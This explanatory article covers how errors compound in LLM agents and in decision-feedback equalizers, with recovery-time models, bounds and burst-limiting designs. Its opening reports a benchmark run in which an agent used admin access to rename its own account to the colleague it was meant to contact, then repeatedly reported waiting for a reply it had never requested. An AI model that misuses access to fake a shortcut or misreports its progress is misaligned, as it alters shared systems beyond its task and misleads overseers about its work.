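# When an AI agent's own errors cause more errors: recovery, runaway failure and how to limit it

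## How an agent's mistakes become part of its input

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in repeated steps, choosing actions and reading their results. A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before each step, the model reads a record of the task so far, much of which it wrote itself. An early mistake stays in that record and can make later actions more likely to be wrong. Agents often correct themselves or move on to work that the mistake doesn't affect. In other runs, errors keep causing more errors until the time or budget runs out.

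*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that ended badly in this way. In a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. It had logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it used the user administration page to change the name on its own account to "Alex Turner" instead of searching the directory for Alex. It then sent a different colleague its question, addressed to Alex, and waited. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 98 actions and 22 minutes, with nothing copied and the account still under the wrong name.

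The task comes from a benchmark of 175 office tasks in which other language models play the colleagues. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the benchmark, had already reported a similar trick, in which an agent that could not find the right person in the chat renamed another user to that person's name. The paper described this as a fake shortcut around the hard part of the task. Wang and colleagues also trace what happened afterwards. Only two of the 98 actions, the renaming and the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent. The agent twice read a result that showed something was wrong, and did not act on either one.

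### How output returns as input

An agent's model works inside a harness, the software that builds the model's input, calls tools such as a browser or a terminal, and keeps records. InfoQ (2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model its instructions and the user's message. The model's output may contain reasoning, typically steps in a plan, or a request to call a tool. The harness runs the tool and collects the result. It then appends the reasoning and the tool call to the original prompt and passes the longer text back to the model. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished.

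A step is one round of model output, action and observed result. A run, which many papers call a trajectory, is the whole sequence of steps on one task. (The meaning of "turn" varies. Each of the 81 turns of waiting was a single action, but one turn in OpenAI's usage can hold many steps.) The context is the text that the model reads before a step, and it grows during a run. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* points out that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in one turn and exhaust the context window, the maximum number of tokens, input and output together, that the model can use in one call. The harness then has to shorten or drop some of the context, and what remains determines which old mistakes the model will read again.

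In the renaming run, the agent's output became part of its input by two routes. The first was the context, which held the agent's statement that it had asked Alex, followed by a growing series of reports that it was waiting. The second was the chat system, which now listed an account under the false name Alex Turner. A harness can delete the written record or restore an earlier version of it, but Wang and colleagues note that this would not restore the account's old name.

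### The baseline of independent steps

The simplest model of a long task ignores the loop altogether. Suppose a task needs N steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and no step affects any other. The probability that all of them succeed is p multiplied by itself N times, or p^N. To find the length H at which this probability has dropped to a chosen level s, set p^H = s and take logarithms:

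H = ln(s) / ln(p)

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) call H the horizon length and usually set s at one half. For p = 0.99, the formula gives 68.97, so the chance of a flawless run falls below one half at 69 steps. For p = 0.999, it falls below one half at 693 steps. A stricter standard shortens the horizon. With p = 0.99, the chance of a flawless run stays above 90% for only 10 steps.

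Sinha and colleagues draw a hopeful conclusion from the formula, which is that progress that looks negligible on a test of single steps can matter a lot on long tasks. Raising p from 0.8 to 0.9 moves the halfway point from 4 steps to 7, while raising it from 0.99 to 0.999, less than one percentage point, adds more than 600 steps.

The formula uses a fixed N, but in practice errors lengthen a run. Xu and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash, which came fourth among the dozen models they tested, completed about a third as many tasks as the best model and averaged 40 steps per task, compared with the best model's 27. In its runs, they saw it get stuck in loops or explore aimlessly.

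### LeCun's argument and the reply

The computer scientist Yann LeCun, then at Meta, drew a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same algebra. In a debate at New York University in March 2023, he showed a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model produces its output token by token, predicting each one from those before it. If each token has probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which is p^N with tokens in place of steps. At an error rate of 1%, a 100-token answer is correct about 37% of the time (*Beyond Exponential Decay*, 2025). LeCun repeated the argument in a lecture at Harvard (*Objective-Driven AI*, 2024) and called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

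The argument assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every point, and that the model never corrects one. Sinha and colleagues adopt these assumptions for their own formula but drop them in their experiments. LeCun conceded in an interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*) that independence is "a very strong assumption", and then said that the drift is exponential.

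The usual explanation of why errors compound does not match the formula (1 − e)^n. *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, a forum post, quotes a defender of LeCun's view who gives the example of a model writing chess commentary. The model writes that a player has captured the queen when nobody has, then continues as though this were true, and the later moves degenerate into nonsense. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) describes the same mechanism under an older name, "self-delusion", in which the model predicts from text it has already produced and cannot go back and change. In both accounts one error causes others, but the formula depends only on the chance of a first error. It treats the answer as lost after that, however many errors follow. The effect of an error on later errors matters only if the answer can still be saved, which the formula rules out.

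LeCun's critics in that debate said that a model can recover from an error. If it writes out its reasoning, it may reach a wrong estimate, notice, and revise it, so the probability of error rises and then falls. LeCun's defender accepted this for factual errors but maintained that a long output drifts ever further from the human text the model trained on, into situations where it has seen no examples of correct behavior. Supplying those examples would take a collection of model mistakes and corrections many times larger than the internet. The post's answer is that a model need only learn to correct small deviations as they appear, and that its output can make sense without closely resembling any existing text. The defender's worry about training is serious and gives reason to expect poor recovery in some situations, but it does not establish that recovery fails in general. For an agent with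 a job to do, what matters is whether it can correct factual errors.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, points out that the argument's algebra is sound but its assumptions need to be tested against real systems. Miranda proposes an alternative model, a chain with two states, on track and off track, in which an off-track system has some probability of getting back on track at each step.

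Wang and colleagues use a similar model with a third state for irreversible failure. In their example, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability 0.03 per step, and a contaminated run fails irreversibly with probability 0.05 per step. If contaminated runs never recover, about 10% of runs have not failed after 100 steps. If they recover with probability 0.25 per step, a contaminated spell lasts a little over three steps on average, and about 60% of runs survive 100 steps, with nearly all of the survivors clean at that point. The agent makes mistakes at the same rate in both cases. The p^N curve leaves out recovery, and these numbers, though invented for illustration, show how much it can matter.

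### Independent errors, bursts and runaway failure

When an agent can correct its errors, they can follow one of three patterns. They may be independent, in which case an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at the next, and p^N correctly gives the chance of a flawless run. They may come in bursts, where one error makes others more likely until the agent is free of the effects. The number of steps from the first error to that point is the recovery time. Or the errors may sustain each other so strongly that there is no reason to expect recovery within the run, which is called runaway failure.

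*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) models runaway errors with a formula in which the probability of failure at each step is a baseline q plus a constant c times the expected number of earlier errors. If q stays the same, the probability of failure at step t is q(1 + c)^(t−1). With q = 0.01 and c = 0.05, so that each earlier error adds five percentage points, the probability rises from 1% at the first step to about 11% by step 50, and the formula gives impossible values above one before step 100. The paper presents this as a qualitative approximation and does not fit q or c to data. The growth also depends on the formula's assumption that errors are never removed and keep their full influence forever. If that influence faded, or if the agent repaired some errors, the growth could stop.

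An average error rate cannot distinguish these patterns. Ten wrong steps in a hundred may be ten separate slips, two bursts of five, or one collapse over the last ten steps. A cluster of errors also doesn't prove that the first caused the rest, because the agent may have reached a hard part of the task. *Beyond Exponential Decay* makes a related objection to LeCun's uniform error rate e, arguing that it averages over very different kinds of tokens. Averaging over steps has the same problem, because renaming an account in a shared system is not comparable to checking an inbox again.

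The 81 turns of waiting in the renaming run look like runaway failure, but we can't confirm that from a single log. We don't know what the agent would have done on the next turn, or how often the same agent recovers from the same position.

### Self-conditioning and the length of the context

Sinha and colleagues coined the term "self-conditioning" for a model's tendency to err more often because its context contains its own earlier errors. This effect would produce bursts of errors or worse. They suggest that it comes from training, because a model that has learned to produce the most likely continuation of a text will tend to continue a text full of mistakes with more mistakes.

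Accuracy can also fall over a run because models often do worse as their input gets longer, whatever it contains. Both this effect and self-conditioning make late steps less accurate than early ones, so a falling curve alone doesn't show which is responsible. Holding the length fixed and changing the content separates them. If a model does worse at its hundredth turn than at its first even when all 99 earlier answers in its context are correct, the drop is due to length. If it does worse still when some of those answers are wrong, the additional drop is due to self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues found both effects when they planted errors in the histories of several models. Removing any earlier text helps with length, but countering self-conditioning requires removing the text that contains errors.

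A new error also differs from an inherited one. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running sum, adding a number each turn. Suppose a model makes a slip at turn 10 that leaves the total 7 too high, then adds the next number correctly at turn 11. The total is still wrong, but their measure of step accuracy counts turn 11 as correct because the model made no new mistake. This is step recovery, a return to correct steps after an error. Task recovery means succeeding at the task despite the error, which here would require someone or something to subtract the 7. In the renaming run, most of the 81 turns were arguably reasonable on their own, since an agent that has asked a colleague a question may well wait for the answer. But this agent had not asked Alex, and every further report of waiting repeated the false premise that it had.

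A radio or cable receiver can have the same problem. Each symbol it receives overlaps with echoes of earlier ones. A common design, the decision-feedback equalizer, subtracts those echoes using its own decisions about what the earlier symbols were. When one of those decisions is wrong, the receiver subtracts the wrong echo and becomes more likely to misread the next symbol.

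## How errors spread and die out in a decision-feedback equalizer

A digital transmitter sends symbols at a fixed rate. The simplest scheme uses two symbols, a positive pulse for +1 and a negative pulse for −1, and the receiver has to decide which one was sent. Telephone lines, radio paths and magnetic disks smear each pulse, so its tail overlaps the symbols that follow. This overlap is called intersymbol interference, and it gets worse at higher symbol rates because the same tail covers more symbols.

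An equalizer is a filter that reduces this interference. The conventional kind takes copies of the received signal at several delays, multiplies each by a fixed weight, called a tap, and adds them up so that the tails nearly cancel. *Decision-Feedback Equalization for Digital Communication over Dispersive Channels* (Austin, MIT, 1967) derives and analyzes the decision-feedback equalizer, which calculates the tails of past symbols from its own decisions and a measurement of the channel. The equalizer keeps a fixed number of its latest decisions in a feedback register, which drops the oldest whenever a new one comes in. A channel that spreads each symbol over five symbol periods needs a register that holds four decisions.

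Some interference also comes from later symbols, whose pulses begin to arrive early. The register can't remove this interference, so a second filter, the forward filter, has to suppress it. Austin compared two equalizers with 21 taps each on a five-symbol channel. The conventional one has a symmetrical set of taps, which leaves ten free values to suppress interference from both earlier and later symbols. The decision-feedback equalizer uses four taps for the register and can use the other 17 to suppress interference from later symbols.

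A wrong decision gives the subtracted tail the wrong sign, so the interference doubles instead of vanishing. The risk of further errors lasts as long as the register holds a wrong decision.

### One echo and no noise

The smallest example has a single echo and a register that holds one decision. Let a(k) be the symbol at time k, either +1 or −1, and let h be the strength of the echo relative to the symbol. The received value is

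a(k) + h·a(k−1)

The receiver subtracts h times its decision about a(k−1). It then decides on +1 if the result is positive and on −1 if it is negative. When the earlier decision was right, only a(k) is left. When it was wrong, the receiver has subtracted −h·a(k−1), and the result is

a(k) + 2h·a(k−1)

Suppose noise causes one wrong decision and then stops. If h lies between −1/2 and 1/2, the leftover term 2h·a(k−1) is smaller in magnitude than the current symbol and can't reverse the sign of the decision. The next decision is therefore right, the register no longer contains an error, and the recovery time is one symbol.

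If |h| is greater than 1/2, the leftover is larger than the symbol and alone determines the decision. The decision is right only when the new symbol has the same sign as the leftover, which on random data is half the time. The burst therefore has an even chance of ending at each symbol, and the mean recovery time is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 symbols. About one burst in a thousand lasts more than ten symbols. Recovery is the same for any echo above the threshold, whether its strength is 0.6 or 6.

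For some symbol sequences, one wrong decision makes every later decision wrong. Suppose h = 0.8 and the receiver decides on −1 when the true symbol is +1. The next true symbol is −1, so the received value is −1 + 0.8 = −0.2. The receiver subtracts 0.8 × (−1), gets +0.6 and wrongly decides on +1. The next true symbol is +1, so the received value is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The receiver subtracts 0.8, gets −0.6 and wrongly decides on −1. The errors continue as long as the symbols alternate. For h below −1/2, a constant sequence has the same effect.

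This is a pure case of runaway failure, but it lasts only while the input symbols keep alternating. Random symbols alternate for 20 periods in a row with a probability of about one in a million, and the probability that they alternate forever is zero.

Noise can make one error lead to another below the threshold, and it can end a burst above it. Assume Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. With a clean register, the receiver errs on about 0.04% of symbols. After an error, an echo of h = 0.3 leaves a margin of only 0.4 when the leftover opposes the symbol, and the chance of another error rises to about 4.6%. An echo too weak to cause an error without noise can therefore make one about a hundred times more likely. With h = 0.8 and alternating symbols, each decision has about a 2.3% chance of being right by accident, so the burst that would be endless without noise ends after 44 symbols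 on average. *Decision–Feedback Equalisation with Fixed–Lag Smoothing in Nonlinear Channels* (Bartel, 2006) reports a similar effect in simulations of underwater sound links with a modified equalizer, where adding noise sometimes shortened the mean burst.

Engineers still use equalizers with a single feedback tap as models. In March 2026 slides on a draft Ethernet standard, IEEE 802 participants discuss a reference receiver with 15 forward taps and one feedback tap. They point out that the draft models the feedback as if every decision were correct, so it leaves out error bursts.

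### Austin's model of the register

With a longer register, one correct decision no longer ends the burst, because the wrong decision moves to the next place and still produces a wrong tail. Austin treated the contents of the register as the state of a Markov chain, a process in which the chances of the next state depend only on the present one. In the notation used here, 0 is a correct decision and 1 is a wrong one, with the newest at the right. A register of four is error-free at 0000, and a first error changes it to 0001. From there, a correct decision leads to 0010 and a wrong one to 0011. Every state has exactly two possible next states, and recovery is the first return to 0000.

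An exact model would also have to include the sign of each error, so each of the n decisions in the register would have three possibilities, giving 3^n states. Austin ignored the signs, which reduced the number to 2^n, but could then only calculate an upper limit on the chance of an error in each state. A leftover tail is equally likely to help or oppose the new symbol. For the upper limit, Austin counted a helpful tail as zero and an opposing one at its largest possible size.

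Once the transition probabilities are in place, the mean recovery time is

T = s (I − Q)⁻¹ u

Q is the matrix of probabilities of moving from one state with errors to another, I is the identity matrix, s is a row that picks out the starting state 0…01, and u is a column of ones. (Austin's version keeps the error-free state in the matrix and fills its row with zeros, which gives the same answer.) The inverse (I − Q)⁻¹ equals the sum I + Q + Q² + …. The term Qⁿ gives the probability of being in each state with errors after n more decisions, so the sum gives the average number of symbols that a burst spends in each state before it ends.

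For a register of two, the formula is short enough to write out. Let p01 be the chance of an error when only the newest decision is wrong, p10 when only the older one is wrong, and p11 when both are. Then

T = [2 + p01 / (1 − p11)] / (1 − p10)

A wrong decision takes two symbols to pass through the register, so every burst lasts at least two symbols. T is 2 if none of these states leads to further errors.

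The formula also shows that both the strength and the delay of an echo matter. With a single echo of 0.8 and no noise, if the echo arrives one symbol late, p01 and p11 are one half, p10 is zero, and the mean is 3. If it arrives two symbols late, only p10 matters and the mean is 4. The later echo does more harm because the new error comes when the old one was about to leave the register, so the wait starts over.

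### Recovery by guesswork

When noise drowns the signal, every decision becomes a guess, with a chance of one half of being right. Recovery then takes as long as it takes to toss n heads in a row with a fair coin. To get n in a row, one must first get n − 1 in a row, which takes T(n−1) tosses on average, and then toss once more. Half the time that toss fails and the count goes back to zero. So

T(n) = T(n−1) + 1 + T(n)/2

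which simplifies to T(n) = 2T(n−1) + 2. Starting from T(0) = 0, the values are 2, 6, 14 and 30, and in general

T(n) = 2^(n+1) − 2

The guessing case is the worst case for a receiver of this kind. The wrong tails in the sum have one combined sign, so they can only harm a new symbol of the opposite sign. If both symbols are equally likely, the tails can cause a wrong decision at most half the time, and symmetric noise doesn't raise this limit. Each decision therefore has at least an even chance of being right, and the mean recovery time can't exceed 2^(n+1) − 2, however strong the echoes are.

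The result assumes that the symbols are independent and equally likely, the noise is independent from one decision to the next, and later symbols do not interfere. Under these conditions, a two-symbol equalizer always recovers eventually, but recovery may take a long time. For a register of 20, the limit is 2,097,150 symbols.

Worst-case recovery takes much longer with more symbol levels. With four levels, a guess is right a quarter of the time, and the same argument gives 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 340 symbols for a register of four, compared with 30 for two levels. Austin expected somewhat longer recovery with more levels, partly because a large disturbance then causes an error whichever sign it has, whereas with two levels a disturbance in the direction of the true symbol does no harm.

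### What Austin found

Austin simulated the equalizer on channels with the greatest total interference possible for their length. On such a channel of length five, the output of the receiver's first filter for each symbol also contains the four symbols on either side, at 4/5, 3/5, 2/5 and 1/5 of that symbol's strength, nearest first. The receiver was given an exact description of the channel. The table gives error rates for a decision-feedback equalizer with 21 taps at three signal-to-noise ratios, measured in decibels (dB). At 8 dB the signal has about 6 times the power of the noise, and at 14 dB about 25 times.

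| Signal-to-noise ratio | Channel of 2 symbols | 3 symbols | 4 symbols | 5 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dB | 0.160 | 0.212 | 0.243 | 0.273 |
| 8 dB | 0.0342 | 0.0715 | 0.118 | 0.143 |
| 14 dB | 0.000136 | 0.00154 | 0.00620 | 0.0145 |

At 8 dB on the five-symbol channel, a conventional equalizer with the same number of taps had an error rate of 0.134, slightly lower than the 0.143 with feedback. At error rates this high, the extra interference from wrong decisions outweighed the benefit of feedback. At 14 dB on the two-symbol channel, the conventional equalizer had an error rate of 0.00628, about 46 times the rate with feedback. Austin used "threshold" for the signal-to-noise ratio at which the two perform equally well, and found it to be between about 8 and 14 dB on these channels.

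The reason that feedback wins so clearly above the threshold lies in how bursts enter the overall error rate. Austin divided the sequence of decisions into bursts and the error-free stretches between them, called guard spaces. A burst counts as over once there have been as many correct decisions in a row as the register holds. The error rate is then

errors per burst / (mean guard space + mean burst length)

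and the mean guard space is one divided by the chance of a first error. Suppose that a first error occurs once in 10,000 symbols and starts a burst of 20 symbols, eight of them wrong. The overall rate is 8/10,020, about eight times what it would be if errors never spread. That is a real cost, but with little noise the better cancellation of echoes reduces first errors by far more than a factor of eight. At an error rate of one in 10,000 on the two-symbol channel, the decision-feedback equalizer needed about twice the signal power that a channel without echoes would need, and the conventional equalizer about nine times.

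### Why rarer bursts lasted longer

In Austin's simulations, less noise made bursts rarer but not always shorter. As the noise decreased from the guessing regime, the mean recovery time fell at first, then rose steeply past about 2 dB until it reached a maximum.

Strong noise can cause a first error by itself. Above a signal-to-noise ratio of about 2 dB, noise is seldom strong enough to do so, and interference from later symbols can't cause an error alone, so most first errors need both at once. The noise soon returns to its usual low level, but the unfavorable pattern of later symbols takes some time to pass through the forward filter. Meanwhile, the wrong decision doubles the echo of its symbol instead of cancelling it.

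Austin worked through an example on the five-symbol channel at 20 dB. After a first error under the worst pattern of symbols, the second decision was almost certain to be wrong, mainly because of the doubled echo. At the third decision, the echoes of the two wrong decisions partly cancelled, but most of the interference from later symbols now opposed the right decision, so another error was likely. The chance of an error stayed high until every symbol in the original pattern had gone by, then fell back to one half or less.

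So the errors that still occur in good conditions tend to happen in circumstances that cause more errors. This also breaks a condition of the guessing limit, because the later symbols interfere and are no longer independent of the first error. Austin noted that recovery would be considerably faster after an error caused by noise alone, such as a click on a telephone line. Equalizers with 21 taps had longer error bursts than those with 11, because a longer forward filter holds the bad pattern for longer.

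Strong noise changes slowly from one decision to the next, so noise that pushed the first decision the wrong way is likely to push the next one in the same direction. On these channels the doubled echo pushes the other way, and the two partly cancel. This is one reason recovery became quicker than guessing as the noise fell toward 2 dB.

When noise was low, errors were too rare for Austin to measure bursts with an ordinary simulation. Austin therefore froze an unfavorable pattern of symbols in the simulated channel, fed in noise until an error occurred, and then let the symbols move on. Writing a wrong decision directly into the register would have been simpler, but Austin considered this valid only when the signal-to-noise ratio was very high and successive noise values were almost unrelated. At lower ratios, a planted error lacks the lingering noise that accompanies a natural one, so the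 burst that follows may differ in length.

The longest bursts in the simulations lasted about five or six times the mean, and the standard deviation of the burst length was always below the mean. Austin took this as evidence that very long bursts were not a practical problem. But the longest simulated burst is not an upper limit. If a burst has the same chance of ending at each symbol, as in the one-echo case, the longest of a few hundred will typically be about six times the mean, and a longer simulation would find longer ones.

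### Bounds for longer registers

Reuter, Allen and colleagues (2001) explain in *Mitigating Error Propagation Effects in a Decision Feedback Equalizer* that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of feedback taps. A register of 20 decisions has about a million states if each decision is marked only as right or wrong, and 3.5 billion if the sign of each error is also recorded. Duttweiler, Mazo and Messerschmitt (1974), in *An upper bound on the error probability in decision-feedback equalization*, reduced this number by grouping together all states in which the most recent error is equally old, which leaves 21 groups for a register of 20.

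The coin-tossing argument carries over to these groups. Let c(j) be the chance of an error when the last j − 1 decisions were right and the one before them was wrong. The mean time to reach j correct decisions in a row is

T(j) = [T(j−1) + 1] / (1 − c(j))

and T(n) is the mean recovery time for a register of n. The states in a group may have different older errors and so different chances of a new one, but using the largest chance in each group gives an upper bound. Suppose that in a register of 20, only the first three echoes are strong enough to matter, and c(j) is one half for those and zero for the rest. The first three decisions take 14 symbols on average, and the other 17 take one each. The total is 31, compared with the general limit of more than two million.

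For equally likely binary symbols, Duttweiler and colleagues gave a special case that needs only one fact about the channel. Suppose that after J correct decisions in a row, the older echoes are too weak to cause an error, even if all the older decisions were wrong. In the worst case, it takes an average of 2^(J+1) − 2 further decisions to get J correct ones in a row, and half of them, 2^J − 1, are wrong. Including the first error, a burst has at most 2^J errors on average, so when noise is low, error propagation multiplies the error rate by at most that factor. With a single echo of 0.8, J is 1 and the factor is 2. If the echo is below 1/2, J is 0 and the factor is 1, which agrees with the direct calculation. The factor depends on the number of strong recent echoes, not on the length of the register.

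Altekar and Beaulieu (1993) later derived bounds on the error probability that are significantly tighter in some cases. These bounds hold for any noise whose distribution is symmetric with a single peak.

### Classes of channel and sequences that never recover

Bounds of this kind give little information about which channels recover quickly. *Recovery times of decision feedback equalizers on noiseless channels* (Kennedy and Anderson, 1987) showed that all channels fall into a finite number of classes, and that every channel in a class recovers from errors in the same way. With one echo, there are three classes, with boundaries at h = −1/2 and h = 1/2. Small changes in the echo that don't cross a boundary never change a decision.

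The same reasoning applies to two echoes, h1 and h2. Without noise, a decision depends only on whether some combination of wrong tails, ±2h1, ±2h2 or ±2h1 ± 2h2, outweighs the symbol. Setting each combination equal to 1 gives eight straight lines in the plane of h1 and h2, which divide it into 29 regions. These regions are the 29 classes of two-tap channel in *Operational Aspects of Decision Feedback Equalizers* (Kennedy, 1988), a doctoral thesis that brings this work together.

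In some classes, certain data sequences keep the receiver in error forever, as the alternating sequence does for h above 1/2. Kennedy calls these pathological sequences. *Error Propagation and Recovery in Decision-Feedback Equalizers for Nonlinear Channels* (Tsimbinos and White, 2001) considers them of little practical interest because their structure is so special that they have probability zero in a communications system. That is a fair conclusion for random data, but it would not cover a source that repeats a fixed pattern for long stretches.

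Kennedy and Anderson also rejected the plausible rule that an equalizer recovers quickly from errors if the channel is minimum phase, meaning that its energy arrives as early as its frequency response allows. A channel with a single echo is minimum phase whenever |h| is below 1, but the equalizer can fail to recover when h = 0.8.

### The passivity condition

A simple way to guarantee recovery is to require that the echoes can never outweigh a symbol, even if every past decision was wrong:

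2(|h1| + |h2| + …) < 1

Engineers call this an open eye, after the gap in the middle of a plot of overlapping received pulses. Tsimbinos and White call the condition restrictive and note that it may not always be easy to satisfy. In *Channels leading to rapid error recovery for decision feedback equalizers*, Kennedy, Anderson and Bitmead (1989) found a weaker condition that still guarantees recovery. It comes from passivity theory, the study of systems that cannot give out more energy than they take in.

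For binary symbols the argument is short. Let e(k) be the true symbol minus the decision, which is 0 when the decision is right and +2 or −2 when it is wrong. Let v(k) be the interference that remains after the subtraction:

v(k) = h1·e(k−1) + h2·e(k−2) + …

Without noise, an error can happen only if v(k) opposes the symbol and is at least as large. The product e(k)·v(k) is then −2 or less. Since e(k)²/2 is 2 for any error, it follows that

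e(k)·[v(k) + e(k)/2] ≤ 0

at every symbol after the first error, with zero when the decision is right. The first error is an exception because noise caused it. If the register was clean, v was zero at that point and the expression is +2. Added up over the whole burst, the total therefore can't exceed 2.

Frequency analysis gives a limit from the other side. Let H(ω) be the channel's frequency response, including the main symbol. Its real part is

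Re H(ω) = 1 + h1·cos ω + h2·cos 2ω + …

The term in square brackets is the error sequence after it has passed through a filter with response H(ω) − 1/2. If Re H(ω) exceeds 1/2 by at least some amount d at every frequency, the total must be at least d times the sum of the squared errors, or 4d for each error. Since the total is at most 2, there can be no more than 1/(2d) errors in the burst. The condition for guaranteed recovery is therefore

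Re H(ω) > 1/2 at every frequency ω

With one echo, the real part is 1 + h·cos ω, whose minimum is 1 − |h|. This is above 1/2 exactly when |h| is below 1/2, the same threshold as in the direct calculation. The bound on the number of errors is looser. For h = 0.3 it allows two errors, but only the first can occur. Kennedy and colleagues proved that when the minimum is above 1/2, the equalizer recovers in finite time whatever errors the register contains at the start and whatever data follow, so there are no pathological sequences.

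The gain over the open-eye rule is large for channels whose echoes fade steadily. For example, if the echoes measure 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on, each 0.9 times the one before, their sizes add up to 9, far above the open-eye limit of 1/2. But the lowest value of Re H is 1/1.9, or about 0.526, so the channel passes.

A direct check shows why it recovers. A first error leaves interference of 1.8, which shrinks by a tenth with each correct decision and falls below 1 after six symbols, so only those six symbols are at risk of a second error. If a second error occurs, its interference has the opposite sign and cancels most of the first, so a third error is impossible. *Error Recovery of Decision Feedback Equalizers on Exponential Impulse Response Channels* (Kennedy and Anderson, 1987) had already identified channels of this kind as favorable, with a limit on recovery time that depends on how fast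 the echoes fade.

A channel that fails the condition may still recover quickly on ordinary data, but it is not guaranteed to do so for every sequence. With one echo above 1/2, for example, the mean recovery time is only two symbols.

### How close the bounds come to real recovery times

Kennedy concluded in the 1988 thesis that the bounds from Markov chains were too conservative for practical use, whereas the passivity results agreed well with practice. The Markov chain bounds are conservative because they have to hold for every channel, including those in which every place in the register is dangerous, and few real channels are like that. Kennedy's conclusion also covers the bounds in *Tight bounds on the error probabilities of decision feedback equalizers* (1987), where Kennedy, Anderson and Bitmead had extended the noiseless analysis to noisy channels.

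Later work used more information about the channel. Beaulieu (1994), in *Bounds on recovery times of decision feedback equalizers*, expressed the mean recovery time from each state in terms of the states that could follow it, and obtained upper limits several orders of magnitude smaller than earlier ones in some practical cases. Beaulieu also treated recovery from a single channel error separately from recovery at startup, when the register may contain anything. Choy and Beaulieu (1997), in *Improved bounds for error recovery times of decision feedback equalization*, tightened the limits further in a numerical example, especially at high signal-to-noise ratios.

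Tsimbinos and White explain how much it helps to consider the echoes in order of age. On many channels, only the recent echoes can cause errors without noise. Recovery is therefore slow until the last error has moved past the strong echoes, and quick after that. In the earlier example with a register of 20, the first phase took 14 symbols and the second took 17.

These results all concern averages or upper limits. Bartel looked for a formula for the full distribution of recovery times, which would give the chance of a burst longer than a given length. Bartel found no closed form for registers of arbitrary length, even for binary symbols on a channel without nonlinear distortion.

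## How equalizers are designed to limit error bursts

Engineers can limit error bursts by changing how the equalizer removes the echoes the channel creates. They can make it rely less on past decisions, let it wait before deciding, or subtract the echoes at the transmitter instead. They can also accept some bursts and correct the errors afterwards.

### Weaker feedback

The simplest remedy is to subtract less. In the one-echo example, suppose the receiver subtracts g times its last decision, where g is smaller than the echo h. The remaining interference is h − g after a correct decision and h + g after a wrong one. Lowering g therefore reduces the interference after wrong decisions by the same amount that it increases the interference after correct ones.

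With h = 0.6 and the same noise as before (a standard deviation of 0.3), weakening the feedback by reducing g from 0.6 to 0.35 lowers the chance that one error leads directly to another from 37% to 22%. But it also raises the chance of a first error from 0.04% to 0.3%. The overall error rate rises almost sixfold, so weakening the feedback alone does more harm than good on this channel.

Limiting the feedback weights works better when the forward filter can take over part of their job. Reuter and colleagues limit the combined size of the feedback weights and recalculate both filters under that limit. Their setting ranges from 1, which gives the ordinary equalizer with feedback, to 0, which removes the feedback and leaves only the forward filter. The limit has the same effect on the calculation as adding artificial noise to the past decisions. Without it, the filters are calculated as if every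 past decision were right, so nothing keeps the feedback weights small.

That assumption helps explain why bursts can get longer when there is less noise, which Austin also found. In one of Reuter and colleagues' simulations, the ordinary equalizer's mean burst length began to rise once the signal-to-noise ratio exceeded about 11 dB. With so little noise, the calculation produced larger feedback weights, so each wrong decision did more harm.

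### Soft decisions

An equalizer can also feed back a less definite value when a decision is uncertain. In 1967, Austin proposed doing this with a "soft-limiter" in place of the hard choice between +1 and −1. In the simplest version, the receiver feeds back zero when the received value is close to the decision boundary. An echo of size h then remains, whichever symbol was sent. For h = 0.8, the remaining 0.8 can't cause another error without noise, whereas the 1.6 left by a wrong hard decision can. The drawback is that 0.8 also remains when a hard decision would have been right and left nothing.

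Reuter and colleagues combined soft decisions with the limit on the weights. They mainly used four symbols spaced 90 degrees apart in phase. If a received value falls within a narrow wedge around the boundary between two symbols, the equalizer feeds back the average of the two.

They plotted each design's mean burst length against its error rate. As they widened the wedge to about 10 degrees, the burst length fell steeply and the error rate also fell. Beyond that, the error rate rose while the bursts became only a little shorter, so the curve is L-shaped. They then kept the wedge at 10 degrees and tightened the limit on the weights, which gave a second L with its corner at a setting of about 0.7. On both curves, the two measures improve together up to the corner, and past it shorter bursts come with a higher error rate.

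At the corner, the mean burst length had fallen from 7.1 symbols to 2.4, and the error rate was about half that of the ordinary equalizer. (These lengths run from the first error to the last, so a single error counts as a burst of one.) On a second, easier channel, they counted the bursts in a billion symbols:

| Length of burst | Ordinary equalizer | Limited weights and soft decisions |
|---|---|---|
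| 1 symbol | 1,356 | 2,945 |
| 2 symbols | 413 | 53 |
| More than 5 | 517 | 29 |
| More than 10 | 183 | 3 |
| More than 15 | 61 | 0 |
| Longest | 36 | 12 |

The modified equalizer made more than twice as many isolated errors, but few of its errors spread.

The weighted decision-feedback equalizer replaces the wedge with a sliding scale. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Burst-Error Propagation Suppression for Decision-Feedback Equalizer*, used it with two symbols. Let s be the value on which the receiver bases its decision, and d the decision, +1 or −1. The reliability of the decision is

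r = 1 − |s − d|

if s lies between −1 and 1, and r = 1 otherwise. The equalizer feeds back

r·d + (1 − r)·s

If s is 0.1, the equalizer decides +1 with a reliability of 0.1 and feeds back only 0.19. If s is 0.9, it feeds back 0.99. The method therefore does little against a wrong decision that looks reliable, for example when a burst of noise has pushed s well past the decision boundary.

Weighted feedback can still help later in the burst. With an echo of h = 0.8 and no further noise, alternating symbols keep an ordinary equalizer in error forever. With weighted feedback, even if the first wrong decision has full reliability, the next six have reliabilities of 0.60, 0.47, 0.38, 0.29, 0.20 and 0.08, and the eighth decision is right. If the echo is stronger than about 0.85, the reliability settles at a level that keeps the burst going.

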